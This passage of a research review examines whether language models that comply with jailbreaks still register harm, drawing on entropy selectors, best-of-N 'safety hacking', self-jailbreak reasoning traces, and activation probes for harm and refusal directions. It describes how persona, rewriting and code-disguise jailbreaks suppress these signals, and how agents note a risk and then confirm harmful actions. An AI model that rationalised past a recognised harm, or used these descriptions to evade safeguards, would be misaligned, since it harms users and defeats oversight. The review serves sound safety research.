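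| Model | Entropy of safe answers | Entropy of harmful answers | Defence rate before | Defence rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 84.3% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 84.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 82.8% | 99.9% |

Control runs suggest that the confidence signal caused the improvement. Random rewards left the defence rate of Llama-3.1-8B almost unchanged at 85.2%, and reversing the reward lowered it to 72.1%. The trained model also kept its other abilities, scoring 51.2% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 49.0% before training. Attacks that adapt to the model were harder to resist. The abstract gives a defence rate of at least 89%, but the Qwen models' rate against one adaptive attack was only 71% to 89%.

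Shen and colleagues conclude that aligned models intrinsically "know" when to refuse. But all four models already refused more than 80% of the jailbreak prompts before this training, so *Safety Instincts* may only show how to strengthen a model's usual behaviour, in this case refusal. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied a related method that rewards a model for agreeing with itself, and found that it "reinforces whatever behavior dominates", whether safe or harmful. Training a model that usually complies with jailbreaks on the entropy reward would show whether that reward also strengthens compliance.

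The training also drew on some outside information. The prompts came from a dataset built for safety research, where refusing is often right, and Shen and colleagues stopped training after 30 steps because going further increased the risk of refusing harmless requests. A developer with no labelled answers would not know when to stop.

The entropy gap is also less reliable than the averages suggest. It is about one standard deviation for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.58 standard deviations for Llama-3.2-3B. If entropy follows a bell curve of equal width in both groups, a selector that picks the lower-entropy answer from a random pair of one safe and one harmful answer would choose the safe one about 76% of the time for the 8B model and 66% for the 3B model.

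### Why confidence can favour the harmful answer

In Pathmanathan and Huang's student models, which had learned to reason about safety from a teacher model, picking the most confident response made attacks more successful. Confidence can't be a general sign of safety if the most confident responses are safer in some models and less safe in others.

One explanation is that refusals are predictable text. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) notes that safety datasets often put a boilerplate refusal before any explanation. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 77% of the answers from one model with special safety training began with the same five words. A sentence that a model has been trained to produce thousands of times has low entropy whatever the prompt. Shen and colleagues give much the same explanation themselves, describing an aligned model's response to a harmful request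 as a mixture of learned refusal templates. They found the lowest entropy on phrases such as "I cannot" and "Sorry".

If that is the whole explanation, the random refuser would show the same gap, since it could also refuse in stock phrases. Entropy would then identify refusals without showing that the model recognises harm. We could test this by comparing entropy in correct refusals of harmful requests and mistaken refusals of harmless ones. If it were equally low in both, we could not infer anything about harm from the gap.

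Stock phrases can explain why the gap might shrink in the reasoning students, but not why it reversed. These students write out their reasoning before either kind of answer, so a stock refusal makes up less of the text. A difference in training might explain the reversal. The students' unsafe answers resembled the original models' behaviour, which may have been reinforced by more training than the new reasoning, and so produced with more confidence. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appears in both studies, as one of Shen and colleagues' four models and as the starting point for one of Pathmanathan and Huang's students. That makes training a likelier cause than model family, although Pathmanathan and Huang's averages include other students.

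The choice of measure probably matters least. Self-certainty and entropy measure a similar property, and the two studies got opposite results even when both used perplexity. Rewarding low perplexity raised Llama-3.1-8B's defence rate to 98.7%, while selecting the lowest-perplexity response made the students less safe. The comparison isn't exact, because one study used perplexity for training and the other for selection.

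Confidence most likely reflects whichever behaviour training has ingrained most deeply. It can be a useful selector for a particular model, but only after someone has checked on labelled answers whether higher confidence goes with safe or unsafe ones.

### When drawing more makes the answer less safe

Many systems use two selectors in sequence. A safety filter rejects some of the responses, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines safety hacking as returning a response that passes the filter but is unsafe. First the filter lets through a few unsafe responses (contamination), and then the reward model ranks one of them above the safe ones (amplification).

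Drawing more responses makes it more likely that the filter will pass an unsafe one and that the reward model will then select it. Suppose that 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every possible safe response. The system will return such a response at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and at least 99% of the time at N = 500. This is the formula for finding at least one safe answer, applied to the filter's errors.

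Wachi and colleagues tested this with 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts from safety benchmarks. Llama Guard filtered the responses, the Beaver reward model ranked them, and a separate HarmBench classifier judged the one returned. As the number of responses to choose from (N) rose from 1 to 256, the Beaver score rose, but so did the share of returned responses that the HarmBench classifier labelled unsafe, from 9.1% to 13.4%. GPT-5-mini, which scored safety and usefulness together, also gave lower scores at larger N.

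At N = 256, only 1.6% of cases had no safe response among those that passed the filter. In another 11.7%, safe responses were available but Beaver ranked an unsafe one first. When Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept everything else the same, the unsafe share at N = 256 was only 6.8%. Drawing more responses is therefore harmful only when the reward model gives its highest scores to unsafe text. In a simulation with noisier reward scores for the unsafe responses, safety hacking rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. With equal noise, it disappeared by N = 32.

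The rise from 9.1% to 13.4% is modest, and some of these cases may be disagreements between two imperfect classifiers. Wachi and colleagues do not treat either classifier as ground truth. A second filter, ShieldGemma, gave the same pattern with a smaller increase, from 12.1% to 14.8%.

They also tried limiting how strongly selection can favour high-scoring responses. This caps amplification at a level that does not depend on N, but it can't remove unsafe responses that the filter has passed. With Skywork, limited selection did worse than ordinary selection at N = 256 (8.7% unsafe against 6.8%).

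### Selection as a deployed defence

A company that only wants safe output may not care whether the model or the selector provides it. Qiu and colleagues tested selector-based defences on Llama 3 8B, using the small safety classifier Llama Guard 3 1B to score responses. One strong jailbreak attack succeeded 89.7% of the time with no defence. With equal compute, best-of-N reduced this to 58.2% and their method, SAFFRON-1, reduced it to 40.9%.

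Two more elaborate methods, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, score partial answers and extend the promising ones. They work well on reasoning problems but did worse than best-of-N here, with attack success of 75.8% and 79.4%. They call the safety classifier many times during each answer, which uses up the available compute. SAFFRON-1 avoids most of this computation by using a modified classifier that scores every possible next token in a single call. It needed about 60 trillion arithmetic operations to reduce attack success to about 40%, while the best alternative needed 190 trillion. Those figures are for answers of at most 32 tokens.

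Widening SAFFRON-1's search from 1 candidate to 64 cut attack success from 82.7% to 33.6%, so the defence was still far from complete. Qiu and colleagues also point out that the approach suits only closed models, because anyone who has a copy of the model can run it without the selector.

The selector can also add more information when it chooses at every token. Choosing one of eight complete responses adds at most three bits, while choosing one of eight continuations at each of 32 tokens can add 96 bits, enough to steer the text closely. A safe answer from a guided search is therefore weaker evidence about the model than one from best-of-8.

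*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where most of the safety may come from the selector. Its system, InferenceGuard, builds a response in blocks of tokens while an outside cost model scores harm. Each response has a fixed harm budget, and the search heavily penalises continuations that would use it up. The share of responses that stayed within the budget was 91.04% with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety alignment, and 100% with the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. Some of Alpaca's answers would have been safe without any search, so the selector doesn't account for the full 91%.

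"Almost surely safe" means that, under the theorem's assumptions, the best search policy has probability one of staying within a budget measured in the cost model's scores. A response that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless therefore counts as safe. The same type of cost model produced the reported safety rates. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that a cost model from the same project, Safe RLHF, reacts to keywords. It labelled a reply unsafe even though the reply told the user not to attempt social engineering, calling it "dangerous and unethical". Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks for future work, so their safety rates may not hold against a determined attacker.

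### Controls for a sampling study

Before a study attributes the safety of selected answers to the model, it should compare its selector with random choice among the same candidate responses. If the selector uses a filter as well as a ranking, the study should also choose at random among the responses that pass the filter, as Wachi and colleagues did, to separate the filter's effect from the ranking's.

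The selector should not also be the judge, because it would score its own mistakes as safe. Even separate classifiers may miss the same errors if they were trained on similar data, so people should check a sample of the results.

The study should run the same procedure on a model with no safety training, ideally the base model of the one being tested. If the selector makes both models equally safe at the same N, the selected answers provide no evidence that safety training added anything. The study should also report how often a single draw from each model is safe.

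Someone should also read the selected answers. ARGS, one of the methods Ji and colleagues compared with InferenceGuard, was often rated safe only because its answers were very short. Shen and colleagues' rule-based count treats any response that begins with "Hello!" as a refusal, though they also used language models as judges. Wachi and colleagues deal with this by having GPT-5-mini give useless answers a score of zero, as well as unsafe ones. The prompts should also include harmless requests, since a selector that always prefers a refusal could pass every other check.

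## Can a jailbroken model still say that the request was harmful?

Researchers can test whether the model itself, and not just a selector, can recognise harm by asking it. They collect the prompts that the model answered unsafely, show it each one again and ask whether there is a safety risk. They count a yes as recognition, and so as latent safe behaviour. Most of these studies use reasoning models, so the researchers can also show the model its written reasoning.

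### Asking a model about its own failures

Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, ran this test on two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (DeepSeek-8B). They measured attack success on three sets of plainly harmful requests and on the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak. Whenever a model gave an unsafe answer, they showed it the prompt and its own reasoning and asked whether that reasoning had considered safety adequately. The models identified the risk in 44.79% to 100% of these cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Miao and colleagues call this ability latent safety awareness.

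The 100% figure comes from Qwen3-8B on XsTest, where the model answered only 0.5% of the unsafe prompts, probably a single prompt. Its 60% figure on AdvBench is probably based on ten prompts. DeepSeek-8B failed much more often, so its results are more informative. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the usual benchmark sizes.

| DeepSeek-8B | Prompts | Attack success rate | Unsafe answers | Risk identified when asked | Share identified |
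|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | 35.19% | 183 | 150 | 81.97% |
| HexPHI | 300 | 44.00% | 132 | 92 | 69.70% |
| XsTest, unsafe prompts | 200 | 20.00% | 40 | 35 | 87.50% |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 49.90% | 998 | 447 | 44.79% |

Miao and colleagues write that recognition consistently surpasses attack success, but this is false in the last row. Even if it were true throughout, it would mean little, because attack success is a share of all prompts, while recognition is a share of only the prompts on which the model failed. If a model failed on 1% of prompts and recognised 2% of those failures, its recognition would still be higher than its attack success.

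The last row covers WildJailbreak, the only jailbreak benchmark in this test. DeepSeek-8B missed the risk there more often than it found it, even when asked directly and given its own reasoning to read. It did far better on plainly worded requests, so the disguise in the jailbreak prompts probably still worked when the model read them a second time.

### Judging the request from a restatement

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SafeKey*, removed the disguise from the request. They noticed that reasoning models usually begin by restating the request. In the next sentence, the model either raises a concern or starts planning an answer, and this tends to indicate what will follow.

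They attacked a safety-trained 8-billion-parameter model and extracted 148 restatements of the request from its responses to successful jailbreaks. They removed anything about how to answer, then asked the same model to judge from the restatement alone whether the user's intent was safe. It judged 80.4% of the requests unsafe, and GPT-4o judged 59.9% unsafe from the same restatements. So in most of these attacks, the model had written enough to show that the request was unsafe before it began to plan its answer.

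All 148 requests were unsafe, however, so a judge that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Safety training had lowered this model's answer rate on XsTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from 96.8% to 82.6%, which suggests that the model may be overcautious. Part of its lead over GPT-4o may therefore come from a greater tendency to label any request unsafe, rather than from better judgement.

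### Reasoning that notes a risk and overrides it

A reasoning trace can show whether a model mentioned the risk without being asked. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, gave reasoning models 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts and divided each trace into three stages: noticing a risk, analysing it and deciding how to respond. One model judged whether the first stage explicitly named a risk, and a safety classifier judged the final answer.

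In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had named the risk and then overridden it. For DeepSeek-R1 the share was 93.7%. They call this self-jailbreak and sort it into three types, whose shares were similar across five models:

- In 57% to 59% of cases, the model decided that a warning or disclaimer was enough, and answered.
- In 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the request as benign, for example by supposing that the user was a student.
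- In 2% to 5%, it got lost in contradictory conditions set by the prompt.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes similar rationalisations in models that had been trained further on harmless reasoning problems.

These traces are better evidence that the model registered the harm at the time than its answers when re-asked, because nobody had asked it about safety when it produced them. But a model can name a risk without judging that it should refuse the request. If it notes possible misuse and then decides that the user is probably a student, it has considered the harm and misjudged it. The cases with a warning come closer to recognising the harm and answering anyway.

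The written argument may not cause the unsafe answer, either. When Mao and colleagues turned off reasoning in three Qwen3 models, the models still gave harmful answers to 31% to 35% of the prompts, compared with 36% to 42% with reasoning on. Reasoning made harmful answers more common, but the models did not need written reasoning to produce them.

Not all models fail in this way. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested nine models on spoken requests to assistants that share the user's point of view, and checked whether each model understood what the user intended and what harm would result. For seven of the models, all of them open, the most common outcome was neither understanding the harm nor refusing. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, understood 70.7% of the harmful requests but answered half of them.

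### Saying so when asked and knowing at the time

Asking a model whether a text is harmful hints that it is, and the hint can be strong. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 to judge harmful and harmless responses that it had written earlier. When the question came before the text, the model flagged 96% of the harmful responses but also 42% of the harmless ones, including an answer about opening a spreadsheet. When the question came after the text, it flagged 98% of the harmful responses and 9% of the harmless ones. The detection rates were similar despite the large difference in false alarms, so a detection rate alone is weak evidence of how well the model judges harm. Neither Miao and colleagues' test nor the *SafeKey* test included harmless requests.

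*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) asked five open models to identify the harm in a scenario and, separately, to help carry it out. The share of cases in which a model did both well ranged from 4% for human trafficking to 79% for surveillance. But the model learns from the first prompt that there is a harm to find, so a correct answer shows that it can explain the harm, which is easier than noticing it.

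The best-controlled test of whether models recognise harm when asked does not involve jailbreaks. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a computer for a user, on tasks where the danger appears only when the agent combines facts from different screens. In one task, an agent books a 40 °C hot tub for a client whose record says that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each task has a matching harmless version, which in this case uses a pool at 32 °C. The researchers showed the models the relevant pages together and asked whether to proceed or stop.

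| | "Stop" on harmful tasks | "Stop" on harmless twins |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 90–97% | 9–15% |
| Without reasoning | 62–73% | 38–44% |

The models could clearly tell the two apart when they used reasoning, but much of their apparent recognition without it was general caution. When the reasoning models did the tasks themselves, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful actions, even though they had answered "stop" to 81% to 89% of the ones they carried out.

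It is harder to tell whether they knew at the time. *SEAM* also paused one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, just before its final click and asked whether the action should go ahead. The model said "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the client was on a record in view, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read the fact in an email several screens earlier. A correct answer when a model is asked again may therefore show only that it can work out the harm once someone has gathered the evidence for it. In other runs, a later version of the same model, running with reasoning, clearly recognised the conflict. It wrote the conflict down in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs and confirmed the booking anyway.

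Even asking just before the final click reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 with it. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that pushing the stated judgement towards "block" inside three open models barely changed which action the models preferred.

Sometimes a model gives no sign of having considered the harm. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), language models controlled robot arms, and in the 174 runs where they went along with a dangerous task at a burner, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability. The same models named these hazards when asked in text. They may still have registered the danger during the task, and reading their activations at that point might show whether they did.

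Another objection is that judging a finished text may be easier than declining to write it. A model that answers without reasoning usually starts to refuse or comply within its first few words, before any harmful detail exists, whereas a judge reads the whole text. This is a serious problem for tests like Phute and colleagues', which show the model a complete response, but less serious for reasoning models, which finish reasoning before they answer. In Miao and colleagues' test, the model sees only the test question and material it already had when it started to answer. The restatements in *SafeKey* come even earlier.

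### Training a model on its own judgements

If a model's judgements when asked were only a response to the hint, they should do little to improve its behaviour. Miao and colleagues tested this with Safe Trigger, a method that trains a model on safety analyses it wrote itself.

Miao and colleagues first had the model answer 30,000 prompts, split equally between ordinary, harmful and jailbreak ones. For the harmful and jailbreak prompts, they then gave the model the prompt and its own reasoning again and told it to assess the safety of both. The model wrote an analysis and a new answer. They trained the model to produce this analysis between its reasoning and its answer. For ordinary prompts they kept the original responses, so that the model would learn to leave out the analysis when it wasn't needed.

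A second stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the better of two responses more probable relative to the worse one. The model wrote four responses to each of 20,000 new jailbreak prompts. Safe responses ranked above unsafe ones and, within each group, those with an analysis ranked above those without. Where the scores differed enough, training favoured the best response over the worst. The table shows the results before and after both stages.

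| Model | Attack success: AdvBench | Attack success: HexPHI | Attack success: WildJailbreak | Harmless XsTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.92% → 0.38% | 13.33% → 5.67% | 42.80% → 23.20% | 3.2% → 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 35.19% → 4.42% | 44.00% → 13.33% | 49.90% → 17.75% | 4.0% → 2.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.85% → 1.73% | 12.33% → 8.33% | 35.40% → 27.10% | 1.6% → 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 26.15% → 0.58% | 23.33% → 1.67% | 32.45% → 1.45% | 5.2% → 6.8% |

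This is the best reply to the doubts about re-asking. The models wrote their own analyses, attack success fell on every benchmark in the table, and the average refusal rate on harmless prompts hardly changed (3.5% to 3.6%). If the models had become suspicious of every prompt, they would have refused more of the harmless ones. The reported attack success rates are probably too low, because the judge was Llama Guard 3. *SafeKey* checked 50 responses to WildJailbreak prompts by hand and found that Llama Guard 3 had caught only 13 of the 19 harmful ones.

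Training seems to have been necessary. In *R1-ACT*, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried simply telling DeepSeek-8B to decide whether each request was harmful before responding. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 82.7% but was still 51.0%. They then trained models on a similar three-step pattern of understanding, assessment and solution. GPT-4o wrote the assessments, however, so that training can't show whether the model's own judgement was good enough.

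Safe Trigger relied on outside information too. The datasets had already sorted the prompts into ordinary and risky ones, so the model could write the training data without having to identify which prompts needed an analysis. The preference stage also required a judgment of whether each answer was safe.

The size of the improvement also suggests that the model learned something new. If DeepSeek-8B had refused every WildJailbreak prompt whose risk it identified when asked, attack success would have fallen from 49.90% to about 27.6%. Training lowered it to 17.75%, a larger drop than the recognition measured beforehand can explain, so the model probably got better at spotting jailbreaks. The 20,000 prompts in the second stage came from the same collection as the test prompts, which would have helped.

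The same experiments compared Safe Trigger with SafePath, an earlier method that trains a model to open its reasoning with a short safety reminder when a prompt is harmful and leaves the rest of the reasoning alone. On DeepSeek-8B, SafePath reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 16.65%, slightly lower than Safe Trigger did, but the model then refused 12% of harmless XsTest prompts, compared with 2.4% under Safe Trigger. A reminder was therefore enough to make the model more careful on this benchmark. The self-written analyses may have mattered more for telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which recognition requires.

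The *SafeKey* training results give less support to the idea that the models already had the judgement and only needed to use it. One part of the method hides the user's request during training, so that the model must decide how to proceed from its own restatement of the request. Across three models, this reduced the average rate of harmful responses by only 1.7 percentage points. Another part uses labelled examples to train the model's activations to predict whether a request is safe, and this reduced the rate by about 6.5 points. If the restatements already contained a sound judgement that the models were ignoring, hiding the request should have helped more.

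A model that complies with harmful requests may also have lost the ability to call them harmful. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, altered the weights of a Qwen and a Llama model in different ways until all the versions complied with nearly every harmful request. Versions altered by reinforcement learning still said that the requests broke safety policy and deserved refusal, much as the original models did. Versions trained to imitate harmful answers mostly stopped saying so. For Qwen, a reminder to reflect on safety worked much better on the reinforcement-learning version, where harmfulness fell from 5.0 to 1.0 on a five-point scale, than on the imitation-trained version, where it fell from 4.8 to 4.1. For Llama, the reminder worked about equally well on both (5.0 to 2.7 and 4.9 to 2.5), even though the imitation-trained version had largely stopped calling the requests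 harmful.

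## Do the model's internal activations register the harm?

Asking a model whether a request is harmful gives it a hint, and the answer comes after the model has complied. Researchers with a copy of the model can avoid both problems by reading its activations while it processes the request. If a jailbreak prompt produces activations similar to those of a plainly harmful request, the model may have registered the harm and complied anyway. But activations also carry information about topic and wording, and some of what a model computes never affects its answer.

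### Probes, directions and steering

At each layer, a language model stores a long list of numbers for every token. Llama-3.1-8B stores 4,096. A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property off these numbers. A linear probe for harm calculates:

probability of harm = g(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and g converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers set w and b using prompts labelled harmful or harmless, then test the probe on new prompts.

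A simpler method, difference of means, only requires two averages:

v = (mean of h over harmful prompts) − (mean of h over harmless prompts)

The vector v, scaled to length 1, points from the harmless prompts towards the harmful ones. A new prompt's score is h · v. Researchers often measure how well the scores separate the two groups with the AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

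A high AUC shows that the activations contain information that predicts harm, but the model may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internal workings, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers don't use.

To test for cause, researchers steer the model by adding the direction to its activations:

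h → h + λv

λ sets the size of the push. If the model refuses a harmless request after the push, the direction v can influence refusal. Researchers can also remove the part of h that lies along v. If the model then refuses fewer harmful requests, its ordinary refusals depended on that part. A hard enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so a fair test also includes pushes of the same size in random directions.

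### Knowing an answer but never giving it

The clearest formal account of knowledge that a model has but doesn't express concerns facts, not safety. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define how well a model knows the answer to a question by pairing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K depends on how the answers are scored. External scores use only the model's token probabilities, such as the probability of producing an answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Internal scores can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external score.

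One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The candidate answers included two correct ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, and its answer probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three pairs. Asking the model to verify each answer raised this to five. A linear probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, although the model never gave "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 sampled answers.

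Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. They trained the probe on other questions so that it could not memorise the answers. The internal score was higher than the external score for every model and question type, by 40% on average, and the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These gaps are relative, so an external K of 0.5 with a 40% gap would mean an internal K of 0.7. The best external score always came from asking the model to verify an answer, which fits the evidence that models can judge answers better than they produce them.

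On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the candidates for these questions. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1% lowers the figure to 7.2%. Some of these rankings could be luck, especially where the samples contained only a few different wrong answers.

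A thousand failures in a row show that the model rarely gives the answer, but it may still have the knowledge. By the same reasoning, a model that complies with a jailbreak a thousand times may still recognise the harm. The comparison is limited because Gekhman and colleagues' models failed to produce the right name, whereas a jailbroken model can easily write a refusal. A separate test is needed to show whether it recognises that it should refuse.

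### Separate directions for harm and refusal

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from the activations of open models greatly reduced their refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. That direction might have represented harm, refusal or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models have a different direction for each.

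Zhao and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some fixed formatting. At the instruction's last token, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the prompt's last token, they grouped by what the model was about to do, so harmful requests that it answered looked like harmless requests that it answered.

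Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1, according to their slides, so they are nearly perpendicular. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell what each direction represents from refusals alone.

They therefore designed a test in which recognising harm requires an agreeable answer. They gave the model a request, such as one to make a cake, then asked whether the request could cause harm and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". The model normally said "No" about the cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. For a harmful request, reversing the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

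The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because a direction that only made refusal more likely would not produce "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is weaker. Adding that direction also changed "Certainly" to "No" for the harmful request, so it may make "No" more likely whatever the request. An unchanged "No" about the cake therefore doesn't show that the model's judgement stayed the same.

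Jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but for some types the harmfulness signal remained high. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on successful jailbreaks. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of the persuasion-based ones, while the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%.

Training models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. If this finding applies to Kabir and Tiganj's models that learned to imitate harmful answers, those models may still have registered harm internally even though they mostly stopped calling harmful requests harmful.

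### Does a stronger harm signal lead to refusal?

If recognising harm and refusing are separate, strengthening one need not strengthen the other. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls the idea that they are separate the Disentangled Safety Hypothesis. It reports that the directions for harm and refusal were strongly opposed in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9, but almost unrelated in late layers.

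To find a direction for harm that did not include refusal, they switched off the parts of the model most responsible for refusing and trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts. They then added this direction to the activations of three models as they answered 100 ambiguous prompts, such as a request for an effective way to silence someone. The table shows how many prompts each model interpreted as harmful and how it responded to them. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

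| Model | Harmful reading | Refused | Answered with a warning | Answered without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 4 | 38 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 74 | 69 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 | 90 | 6 | 0 |

Only Llama's results fit the paper's title. In Mistral and Qwen, a harmful reading led to refusal more than 90% of the time, so the two signals still seem closely connected in practice. Even Llama's behaviour may not be a failure, because half of the prompts were narrative, and a model that gives a story a grim turn and adds a warning has not necessarily done anything it should have refused.

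Wu and colleagues also strengthened the harm signal with the parts responsible for refusal switched off. The output became more toxic, but the model never refused. This shows that the harm signal has no other route to refusal. The signal could still cause refusal through those parts in a normal model, which is the relevant case for jailbreaks.

### Harmful requests in less common languages

Models often answer harmful requests in languages with little training data, even when they would refuse the same requests in English. They may not understand the requests well enough to recognise the harm, or they may recognise it and not act on it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tests these two explanations using 23 languages and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

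The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages that are common on the web, such as English and Chinese. They refused only 43.9% in six languages that are rare on the web, including Swahili and Khmer. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in those rare languages, so they had not simply stopped refusing.

Aziz and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction from the common languages alone. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama, so the models' refusals normally depend on it. The same direction separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare languages, usually with an AUC above 0.85, including in some cases where the model rarely refused.

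The rare languages did differ in that all their scores were lower. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 3, and that in English harmful requests score 5 and harmless ones score 1. If the scores in Yoruba are 2 and −2, the direction still separates the two groups perfectly, but the model refuses neither. Adding the direction brought back many refusals in the rare languages, though more of it had to be added than in the common ones.

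This suggests a repair that needs little data. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier from the common languages and adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each rare language. They added the direction when the classifier judged a request harmful and removed it otherwise. Refusals of harmful requests rose to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones rose only to 12.7%. They did not retrain the models, so the improvement came from changing how the models used information they already contained.

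A third of the harmful requests still got through, for different reasons in different models. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 93.7% of these harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 67.8% of them harmful, but adding the direction still did not produce a refusal. In Llama, the two causes were about equally common. The title is therefore too strong. The paper's own conclusion is only that a complete absence of harm information can't explain many of the failures. A signal that is present but too weak could reasonably count as a failure of representation too.

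### Jailbreaks that hide the harm

Unlike translation, many jailbreaks disguise the purpose of a request. An early study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models it tested, but jailbreaks that lowered it only a little could still succeed often.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the effect depends on the type of jailbreak. They measured the harm and refusal signals before the answer began and again during the answer, this time using directions calculated from its first 32 tokens. The table shows the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B for prompts that got a harmful answer, with plain harmful requests for comparison.

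| Type of prompt | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Asks the model to play a persona | High | Suppressed | High |
| Rewrites the request to sound acceptable | Suppressed | High | High |
| Disguises the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The persona prompts match Zhao and colleagues' account, in which the model recognises the harm but does not refuse, but the code prompts and rewritten requests do not. Before the model started to answer, its activations for the code prompts looked much like those for harmless requests. For the rewritten requests, the harm signal was even lower than for harmless ones. The model therefore does not always recognise the harm in a jailbreak prompt, at least at the point where it starts to answer. This may be why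 DeepSeek-8B, when asked about its own failures, missed the risk in more than half of the disguised prompts it had answered unsafely.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B are harder to interpret because the paper describes the harm signal for rewritten requests as moderate to high in one place and negative in another. Code prompts again looked harmless before the model answered.

Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it did not recognise the request as harmful. This is plausible, but by then the activations also reflect the harmful text already written, so a harm signal at that stage does not necessarily mean the model understood what the user wanted. The signal could still help stop an answer partway through.

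*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) suggests how a model's internal signal of harm might partly survive a jailbreak. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the attacks suppressed some attention heads (components that move information between tokens), but other heads still carried information about harm. Measuring a single direction in the activations could miss that remaining information.

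HARC is also the name of a training method that teaches a model to activate the harm and refusal signals together on harmful requests. This should help against jailbreaks that work by separating the two signals, but do little when neither signal is present. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of the rewriting attack fell from 47.0% to 6.0%, while that of the code attack fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%.

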